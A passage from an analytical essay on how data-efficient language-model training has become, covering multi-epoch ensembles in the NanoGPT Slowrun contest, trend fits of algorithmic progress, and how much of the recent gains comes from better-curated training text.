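| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | about 3.1 |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | about 3.26 | 3.75 |
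| Unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Four token counts are weak evidence for a constant multiplier. Each curve has three free constants, so a poor fit is hard to detect with only four points. The token counts also span only a factor of eight. For the two recipes with strong weight decay, the points are themselves extrapolations.

At 40 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 4 Scout's training set, the standard recipe's data penalty would be about 0.10. A fivefold saving in text would lower the loss by about 0.03. The fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, so these curves can't show whether the saving would hold at that scale. The evidence is much better for the few hundred million tokens that a person takes in.

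### The NanoGPT Slowrun contest

Q Labs, an AI research group, runs an open contest in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text and try to get the lowest loss on separate text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes four tracks. Three limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a computer with eight H100 chips. The fourth has almost no limit, although the organisers started with a practical ceiling of 64 chips for a week.

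The first entry, on 26 February 2026, was a 2.7-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay that trained in 47 minutes for about $12. Three weeks later, Q Labs announced a tenfold data saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached a 12.9-fold saving by June. The table below uses the reference curve from *q0* to convert the losses of earlier records into multipliers, and assumes one eight-chip computer where an entry doesn't give the number of computers.

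| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | First entry | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 27 February | Average eight models | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
| 7 March | Train each model partly on the previous one's predictions | 3.126 | 8.0 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models, with more repeated use of some layers | 3.045 | 10.1 | 700 |
| 31 March | Train 20 models and average probabilities | 3.024 | 11.0 | 1,470 |
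| 23 April | More models and several design changes | 3.001 | 12.1 | 2,180 |
| June | Scaled-up version of *q0* | 2.987 | 12.9 | Not given |

The contest's first two announced multipliers were 2.4 and 5.5. They were probably calculated against a different reference, because the first entry's multiplier is 3.9 on the June curve.

In the one-hour track, the gains came from better methods at nearly constant compute. Between 26 February and 26 April, the best loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195, which raises the multiplier on the June curve from 3.9 to 6.1. Training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. Entrants improved the model's design, averaged its parameters over time and shuffled the documents between epochs. In the unlimited track, similar improvements combined with far more compute roughly tripled the multiplier.

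Slowrun's 12.9 is not directly comparable with the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compare against a standard recipe that already repeats the text and uses the best model size. Slowrun's baseline is Nanochat, a small open-source training program, and Q Labs describes this baseline as a one-epoch run. Mandal and colleagues also trained a single 1.8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. On the Nanochat reference curve, its multiplier was 2.3 after one epoch and 4.0 after four, so everything beyond four ordinary epochs accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.2 in Slowrun's 12.9.

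The gains seem to carry over to other tests. The scaled-up *q0* ensemble's average score on three question-answering tests matched that of a reference model trained on 16 times as much text. This figure is imprecise because the reference scores barely rise between 800 million and 1.2 billion tokens.

### How *q0* uses hundreds of epochs

Ordinary ensembles spend most of their compute training each model from scratch. The *q0* method gets many models from each training run. Every two epochs, it raises the learning rate, which controls the size of parameter updates, and gradually lowers it again. The higher rate moves the model away from its current solution, and the lower rate lets it settle on another. The program then saves a copy. Two runs of 64 cycles produce 128 copies in 256 epochs.

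After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the correct token alone, such as which wrong tokens were nearly right. When Mandal and colleagues removed this step, the final loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, equivalent to cutting the multiplier from 12.0 to 10.8.

A small sample of separate text then determines how much weight each copy gets. The best group of eight copies included several that were worse on their own but made different mistakes from the others. At 256 epochs, *q0* reached a multiplier of about 12, compared with 10 for eight independently trained models. It matched those models after about 56 epochs.

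### Newer recipes and diffusion models

Small batches also help with repeated text. The batch size is how much text a model processes before each update. Large batches make good use of many chips, but the random variation in small batches seems to protect against overfitting. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens and found that smaller batches raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 40 to 112 for a model about a tenth of that size.

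Further changes, including cutting the documents into new sequences every epoch and applying weight decay to the parameters that represent individual tokens, raised these numbers to 32 and 240. The useful number of epochs therefore depends on the model, the amount of text and the training method, and four is not a general limit. With the best batch size, Min needed a weight decay of only 0.3 for the larger model, whereas 3.2 worked best for Kim and colleagues, who used a fifth as much text.

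Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and the learning rate as the model, text and number of epochs change. On 100 million tokens, the older fixed settings never got the loss below 3.35. The new rules, combined with ensembles, gave 3.27 at 10^19 operations and just under 3.20 at 10^20. More compute now consistently lowered the loss, but a tenfold increase lowered it by only about 0.07.

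Diffusion language models are another way to get more from repeated text. Many of them learn to restore tokens hidden at random, instead of always predicting the next token. Each pass hides a different set of tokens, so the model gets new practice on the same sentence. Kim and colleagues cite two groups, led by Ni and Prabhudesai, that reported advantages for diffusion when data is limited.

But Kim and colleagues object that most recent papers on limited data did not find the best number of epochs, and that none tuned the protection against overfitting. An ordinary model with the usual weight decay is a weak baseline when text repeats many times. A fair test would tune both kinds of model fully and measure how much text each needs. Simple Diffusion did not beat GPT-BERT in the 2025 BabyLM round, but the contest capped repeated text, which may have hidden any advantage from hundreds of epochs.

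*Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) found similar gains outside language, using one recipe for repeated data on molecules, DNA and crystals. The recipe matched established ones trained on up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These multipliers are larger than those for text, but they are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that molecules are easier to learn from.

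### What each further doubling costs

The *q0* results show how quickly returns diminish. If multiplying compute by c multiplies the data saving by m, then doubling the saving at the same rate takes

c^(log 2 / log m)

times as much compute. The table applies this to the results from Mandal and colleagues, with epochs as a rough measure of compute. The last column assumes that compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate given earlier for pretraining.

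| Epochs | Data multiplier | Compute for a further doubling at this rate | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, ordinary training | 2.3 to 4.0 | 6-fold | 1.3 |
| 4 to 56, switching to *q0* | 4.0 to 10 | 8-fold | 1.5 |
| 56 to 256, *q0* | 10 to 12 | 300-fold | 4 |
| 256 to 960, *q0* | 12 to 12.9 | 270,000-fold | 9 |

The last row depends on a difference in loss of only 0.016, so its exact value is unreliable. The slowdown is probably real, though, because repeat runs differed by only about 0.001. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the gains level off, since going from their five-model ensemble to unlimited compute would raise the multiplier only from 3.75 to 5.17.

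These are limits on particular methods, and new methods have moved them before. Slowrun's multiplier went from 5.2 to 10.1 in under three weeks, with about 13 times as much compute and several new ideas. A projection based on compute alone would be too pessimistic if researchers keep finding such ideas. However, even a 12.9-fold saving at the scale of Llama 4 Scout would only reduce that model's 300,000-fold gap with a 12-year-old to about 23,000-fold.

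Leading developers would also need far more compute than small experiments do before ensembles became worthwhile. Baron and colleagues estimate that an ensemble is a better use of compute than a single model only above about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens of text. For 100 million tokens, that is about 2 × 10^19 operations. For 40 trillion, it is about 10^30, or 2,000 times what a compute-optimal model would use to train on that text once.

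Time could be an even harder limit, because small batches require many updates and each update has to wait for the one before it. In Min's example, near-optimal training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 214 epochs and 340 million updates, or 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Using eight times as many chips to speed up each update would still leave about six years. The number of years is very uncertain because the calculation goes far beyond the experiments, which used at most 3 billion distinct tokens.

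Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about using extra compute this way. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, they extrapolate the law from Baron and colleagues to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, where it gives an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule does. They suggest that using far more parameters for each token could help close the gap with people. But the law is based on datasets of at most 400 million tokens, and although it can guide how to spend compute, it doesn't show that the result would come anywhere near human data efficiency.

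## How fast has the data needed for a given performance fallen?

The Slowrun contest tracked data savings on the same 100 million tokens for a few months. A forecast needs a rate that has held for years, and nobody has run such a controlled comparison for a decade. Researchers have instead collected the results of old models and fitted trends to them. These trends show fairly clearly that the compute needed for a given performance falls severalfold a year, but they show much less about how fast the data needed has fallen.

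### Fitting a trend to old models

Ho and colleagues gathered published losses on three standard test sets for language models released between 2012 and 2023. For 231 of the models, they also had the size, the amount of training data and the publication date.

If every model had used the same methods, the scaling law would predict its loss from N and D alone. Newer models tend to do better than that, and the fit attributes the difference to the date. It treats D tokens in year Y as equivalent to a larger number of tokens in a reference year Y₀:

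D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Effective parameters grow in the same way at a rate g_N. With these effective amounts, the scaling law becomes

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The preferred version leaves out E, the unavoidable part of the loss, because the data give a poor estimate of it. The constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two penalties. To turn b into a rate of data saving, divide it by β, so g_D = b/β. When β is small, extra text helps only slowly, and even a small yearly improvement is worth a lot of text. The times for effective data and effective parameters to double are

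T_D = (β/b) × ln 2 and T_N = (α/a) × ln 2.

Since the two growth rates add up, the doubling time for effective compute is

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D).

The preferred fit gives a T_C of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace changed at cut-off years from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. A steady rate therefore describes the period reasonably well, although the data are too sparse to rule out a modest acceleration.

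### Separating data from model size

The same fit gives a separate rate for data. In the preferred version, b is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so effective data grew by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, each year. Effective parameters grew by only 6% a year. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly all the progress was in data efficiency.

However, the 95% interval for b runs from −0.002 to 0.080. With β fixed at 0.040, that range corresponds to anything from a 5% yearly decline in effective data to sevenfold yearly growth. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, a high value of a usually came with a low value of b. The sum of a and b was positive in 95% of the resamples, which is good evidence of overall progress. There is only poor evidence on how to divide that progress between a and b, probably in part because developers increased model size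 and training data while also improving their methods.

The table below converts the central estimates from five versions of the fit into yearly growth factors. One version gives a separate advantage to transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A factor below 1 means newer models used their parameters less efficiently.

| Version of the fit | Effective data | Effective parameters |
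|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| Includes the unavoidable loss, E | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| Allows for similarities between models from the same paper | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gives transformers a separate advantage | 6.7 | 0.64 |
| Counts text again on every pass | 23 | 0.60 |

Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which data efficiency never improved and another in which parameter efficiency never improved. Both predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version, with average squared errors of about 0.049. With no progress in either, the error rose to 0.063. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a co-lead author of the study, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gains from data efficiency to parameter efficiency.

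The formula also assumes that all models released at the same time used equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use less data, extra data will seem less useful than it is, and the fitted effect of time will be too large.

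Ho and colleagues' β of 0.04 is far below the roughly 0.37 found in controlled experiments, which may be a sign of this bias. Dividing b by 0.37 instead would cut the growth in effective data from 2.5-fold a year to about 10% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that one reason is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to distinguish.

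The estimate could instead be too low if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, the true growth in effective data was 1.57-fold a year. The fitted estimate was 2.5-fold when developers with better methods had less data, and 1.18-fold when they had more.

Methods differ a great deal between models of the same age. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency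 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

### Vision and game-playing

Most algorithmic progress in image recognition seems to have reduced the compute needed rather than the data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a similar trend to models that classify photographs from ImageNet. They estimated that effective compute grew about 2.7-fold a year and effective data about 1.5-fold. The uncertainty interval for effective data ran from a 37% decline to nearly fourfold growth a year, so the results do not establish that data efficiency improved. Better use of compute explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement in accuracy as better use of data.

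This doesn't directly contradict the preferred fit for language models, because the vision formula divides progress between data and compute, while the language formula divides it between data and model size and counts any saving in data as a saving in compute too.

Game-playing agents have a more direct record, because researchers routinely publish how performance improves as an agent gains experience. Dorner (2021), cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the best agents' data efficiency on Atari games and simulated physics tasks doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the level of performance. That is an increase of 1.6 to 5.3 times per year. This is good evidence that data efficiency can improve quickly for years, but the agents learned from simulated trials instead of text.

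### Gains that grow with scale

Even the overall trend in compute may not hold for other amounts of training. The rate from Ho and colleagues, extended over about a decade, implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible for this reduction. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to see how much worse the model gets.

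In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most of the improvements saved little compute. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, reduced the compute needed 1.17-fold, and a newer way of representing token positions reduced it 1.44-fold. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of them predicted a 3.43-fold saving, but reversing all four together showed only a 1.33-fold saving. After adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total compute saving of about 76-fold.

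Most of the rest came from gains that grow with compute. The team trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at a range of sizes. Above an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. If an LSTM uses C operations, the saving from switching to a transformer that reaches the same loss is therefore proportional to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28.

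Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the saving, even without new inventions. Switching to Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data also saves more at larger scales.

The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total saving of 6,930-fold by 2023 and attributes close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to gains that depend on scale. Revised calculations put the total at 3,360-fold and that share at 88%. Both totals are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives revised totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from models' test scores but did not have enough data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

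If Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing compute budgets produced part of the historical trend. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that without that growth, the apparent gains would have been much smaller. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method used as a baseline. In one example, Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger modern transformers with LSTMs, and efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year. When the same series is compared with ordinary transformers, it is twice as efficient throughout, with no yearly growth.

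This matters for comparisons with people because people learn from so little text. A compute-optimal model trained on a person's 200 million tokens would have about 10 million parameters and use about 10^16 operations. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. The Slowrun entrants made much faster progress on small amounts of text, but they used far more than 10^16 operations.

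### How wide the range of estimates is

The estimates of yearly compute savings that Ho reviewed for Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his numbers might change from one day to the next.

Some estimates use statistical models like the one in the 2024 study. Others pick a level of performance and track the least compute used to reach it, which can leave only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a more than 200-million-fold reduction in compute over a year.

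Ho points to other weaknesses. Developers often keep their training compute secret, especially for post-training, and models soon score near the maximum on most tests, which makes long trends hard to follow. Developers may also tune models to the tests, which would exaggerate progress. Ho still thinks the rate is probably several-fold a year because different methods agree on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which implies a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year.

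A 10-fold yearly rate would imply a million-fold saving in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models' designs are not very different. Ho thinks gains that depend on scale explain part of this and better training data explains much of the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, total only about 10-fold.

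### Converting compute savings into data savings

Since most estimates concern compute, a forecast of data efficiency has to convert them. Substituting N = C/(6D) into the compute-optimal condition, α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, and solving for D gives

D = constant × C^(α/(α + β)).

Suppose a new method reaches the same loss with k times less compute, and the best way to divide a given amount of compute stays the same. The amount of text then falls by a factor of

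k^(α/(α + β)).

The exponent is 0.55 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.49 with the corrected ones, so the data saving is roughly the square root of the compute saving, k. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the text needed falls about 1.7-fold a year, halving about every 15 months.

| Source of the compute estimate | Compute saving per year | Data saving per year |
|---|---|---|
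| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 operations | 1.35-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the largest budgets up to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, as rounded in Ho's review | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, progress shared by all developers | 3.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Ho's review, 80% interval | 2-fold to 50-fold | 1.4-fold to 7.1-fold |

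Using the square root assumes that better methods improve the use of data and parameters about equally. If a method makes only data three times as effective, the best model stays the same size and needs a third of the text, so compute and data needs both fall threefold. If it makes only parameters three times as effective, the best model shrinks to a third of its size and needs as much text as before. The historical fits cannot separate these two kinds of progress, so the square root is a convenient middle value with little direct evidence to support it.

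Some compute savings even increase the need for text. Epoch AI credits the Chinchilla scaling laws with the equivalent of 8 to 16 months of progress. Under the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, a developer using 1.3 × 10^22 operations would train on about 43 billion tokens. According to the published Chinchilla formula, a developer following the newer rule could reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute, but would need about 183 billion tokens. That is more than four times as much text, whereas taking the square root of the compute saving would predict a 1.9-fold data saving.

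Distillation can also make the square-root conversion overstate data savings. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The conversion would turn this into a nearly sixfold data saving, but BERT had already learned from the full amount of text. The conversion understates the data savings from ensembles like those in the Slowrun contest, which use more compute to save data.

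### Direct measurements of saved text

Controlled experiments can avoid the conversion by counting tokens directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested Canon layers, which add to each token's signal a weighted mix of that signal and those of the three tokens before it. The layers increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. Allen-Zhu trained pairs of models, one with the layers and one without, on the same 1 or 2 trillion tokens in the same order. The models had up to 8 billion parameters.

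At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers matched the ordinary model's best MMLU score after about 30% fewer tokens, a data multiplier of about 1.4. The saving showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. In earlier tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs had mostly hidden the benefit. Because the two 8-billion-parameter models were the same size, the compute saving was also about 1.4-fold, apart from the small amount of compute needed to run the extra layers. Taking the square root of the compute saving would therefore have understated the data saving.

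Allen-Zhu's model with Canon layers also matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after training on a fifteenth as many tokens. Most of that reduction must have come from other changes, including better training text, because the version without Canon layers scored only 0.8 points lower on average across 13 tests.

A single saving like the one from Canon layers does not establish a yearly rate. To keep reducing the data needed by 1.7-fold a year, researchers would need an improvement of this size about every eight months. These improvements would also have to keep their full value when combined, and the four changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together did not.

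## How much of that fall comes from better text?

When developers choose better training text each year, their models can reach the same score on fewer tokens even if the learning method hasn't improved. Suppose a network from 2019 needs a third as many tokens to pass a test when it trains on text selected in 2025. A chart of test scores over time would show a threefold gain in data efficiency, although the network learns no more from any given page. Trends based on test scores, such as the one from Mertens and colleagues, combine gains from better text with gains from better learning methods.

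The difference matters for a forecast because the gains from selecting better text are limited. Once developers have picked out the best text available, further savings have to come from writing better text or from learning more from each page.

### From raw crawl to training text

Most training text starts as a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages, so developers have long curated them before training. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of its data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

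*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern pipeline that starts with pages collected between 2013 and 2024 by Common Crawl, the main public source. The pipeline extracts the main text of each page and uses a classifier to keep the English pages. It then deletes exact copies and blocks known spam and adult sites.

Next, simple rules remove pages such as those with too few words or too many symbols. The usual versions of these rules treat formulas as gibberish and would have kept only 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion remaining documents. The team loosened the rules and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise estimates that the usual rules would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in its web text on these subjects.

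Rules can't detect a muddled argument, so Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 500,000 documents and trained a small model to predict the grades. The pipeline drops any document that the small model scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. It then removes near-copies by comparing first their wording and then their meaning. The second comparison catches pages built from one template, such as a salary calculator repeated for every state.

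| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| After blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion |
| After applying simple rules | 34.2 billion |
| After scoring with the quality model | 23.2 billion |
| After removing pages with similar wording | 7.97 billion |
| After removing pages with similar meaning | 6.42 billion |

The last step, mixing, determines how much of each kind of text goes into training. Li and colleagues removed documents with little useful content, then favoured those that were informative or unlike the rest. This produced a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

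Only 3.5% of the documents were left by the last row of the table, but about 90% of those removed were copies or near-copies. The blocklist, rules and quality model together removed about 18 billion documents, roughly three for each one that remained.

To measure the benefit, the team trained identical models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. The CuraWeb model averaged 48.1% on ten tests. The next best model, trained on a widely used public corpus called DCLM, averaged 46.3%. The gap was about the same after a trillion tokens.

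The rival corpora had also been filtered, so this comparison can't show how much curation reduces compute in total. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares filtered text with a pool that had only basic cleaning. A filter aimed at the tests cut the compute needed for a given score 4.7-fold. The same results imply a reduction of about 2.6-fold for DCLM's more general filter.

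### The text that developers throw away

DCLM contains about 3.8 trillion tokens selected from a pool of 240 trillion. A training run on all of the selected text can be said to use about 29,000 times the 133 million tokens that a 12-year-old has taken in, or about 1.8 million times as many if we count the whole pool.

The lower ratio measures what the model learned from, but the higher one matters for the supply of text because a filter can only choose among pages that already exist. If the pool were a tenth as large, the same filter would leave only about 380 billion tokens, and a developer who wanted more would have to accept worse pages. But many pages in a raw crawl are copies, so 240 trillion tokens overstates how much people had to write.

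CuraWeb's quality scores also depend on text that its token count leaves out. GPT-4o could judge which pages were informative because it had already trained on a very large amount of text.

### Seven training recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates the effects of better text and better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public corpus, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in network design, training procedure and settings. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that were popular on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model's performance.

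Patel and Han compared corpora using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice. They didn't use loss on each model's own corpus because easier text gives a lower loss, even if the corpus is no better. They trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations and looked for the best split between model size and tokens for each combination of recipe and corpus. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the 2019 score.

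| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Training text only | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, better text accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains. If those gains were independent, they would combine to a saving of about 44-fold, but the combined saving is only 15-fold. Better text's share of that 15-fold saving is between about half and nine-tenths, depending on which improvement is counted first.

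Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and text, the sum of one effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, gains that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

A 12-fold compute saving would be a data saving of about 3.5-fold under the square-root conversion from the previous section, but it could be the full 12-fold if better text improves only the use of data. That range works out at 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

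These figures come from very small models. The largest training run used about a 59,000th of Chinchilla's compute, too little to show the full value of designs that keep huge training runs stable or help with long documents. Patel and Han think better recipes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen by measuring the reduction in compute at a fixed small scale.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with research papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES, but it might have done better on tests of programming or law. Patel and Han tuned only the peak learning rate carefully, so the results for recipes are less certain than their error bars suggest. They did not test machine-written text or material bought from experts.

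### Text chosen to match the tests

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen 3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed nearly all the difference to a larger training set that matched the skills people test much more closely.

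Millidge compared this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the 20th century, and to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 might contain more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but hardly anyone measures that. He based the argument on experience instead of measurements, and suggested checking it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han did this at a small scale, and their results support his argument.

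In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says Millidge makes the best case he knows for the importance of data. Ho adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than methods whose benefits grow with scale do.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* studies the effect of choosing training text for particular tests. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten common tests, kept the top tenth, and then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

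| Training text | Average on the ten targeted tests | Average on 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| DCLM's general filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Even among the targeted tests, the compute saving ranged from 1.8-fold on a test of pronoun reference to 10.4-fold on easy science questions. These savings are relative to the unfiltered pool, which here included some machine-written text. A trend based on the science questions would make models look much more data-efficient than one based on the pronoun test.

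Developers can gradually fit their text to the tests without meaning to, by trying several filters and keeping the one with the best scores. Some of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured may have come about this way.

### Different meanings of algorithmic progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Steven Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories.

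| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, rules for updating parameters | The transformer, then probably less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer prompts | Designs that need less memory for long text | Important, but no estimate |
| Fitting training to the hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Can be large at first, but has a ceiling |
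| Better data | Experts' answers, distillation, filtering | Important, but no overall estimate |
| New kinds of training and ability | Human feedback, long reasoning, images | Hard to express as efficiency |

Byrnes tests this breakdown on Nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the 600-fold drop could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on training language models. If they are right, better data accounts for about 45% of the drop not due to cheaper hardware, again on a logarithmic scale.

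Gundlach and colleagues' estimates seem to imply a smaller contribution from data. They attribute 3,360-fold of the historical 22,000-fold compute saving to changes other than better training text. The remaining factor of 6.5, less than a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, covers better text, better tokenisers and anything else they missed.

However, both totals measure savings in compute for a given loss, and Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same corpus, C4. Loss on a fixed corpus is a poor measure of the benefit of better training text. A filter that selects textbook-like pages could help a model answer more questions while making it worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that losses depend on the dataset and that they ran no experiments on data. They cite a separate study that found a 10-fold efficiency gain for DCLM,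 but also found that most older web corpora were within 3-fold of one another.

The results are also compatible because Patel and Han left out the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, the switch to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's split between model size and tokens. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was already a transformer, and they used the best split for every recipe.

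Better text therefore probably explains little of the historical fall in the compute needed for a given loss, but much of the recent improvement in test scores. Ho's estimate of a 10-fold yearly reduction in compute includes the effect of better data. If text accounts for two-thirds of that reduction on a logarithmic scale, everything else reduces compute about 2.2-fold a year. The two-thirds share comes from very small models, though, and may be lower for large ones.

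### Why large models may need less filtering

A small model has few parameters to spare for spam and broken pages, while a large one can learn from them without losing much elsewhere. A developer with a large training budget also uses up a small corpus sooner, and then has to repeat good pages or accept worse ones.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best filter kept the top 3% of text at 10^20 operations and the top 30% at 10^23. If that trend continued, keeping the whole pool would be best by about 4 × 10^24 operations. The pool had already been through basic cleaning, so it was not a raw crawl. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models trained on images and captions.

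Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a model could do without even basic cleaning. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, applied five filters to it, and trained models of several sizes for many epochs. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than with the raw text.

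Large models also benefited from extra pages of shuffled words, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. A model that is large enough and trains for long enough can therefore benefit from some of the text that a filter removes.

Filtering is still useful for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake training on a version with basic cleaning at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, which contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl.

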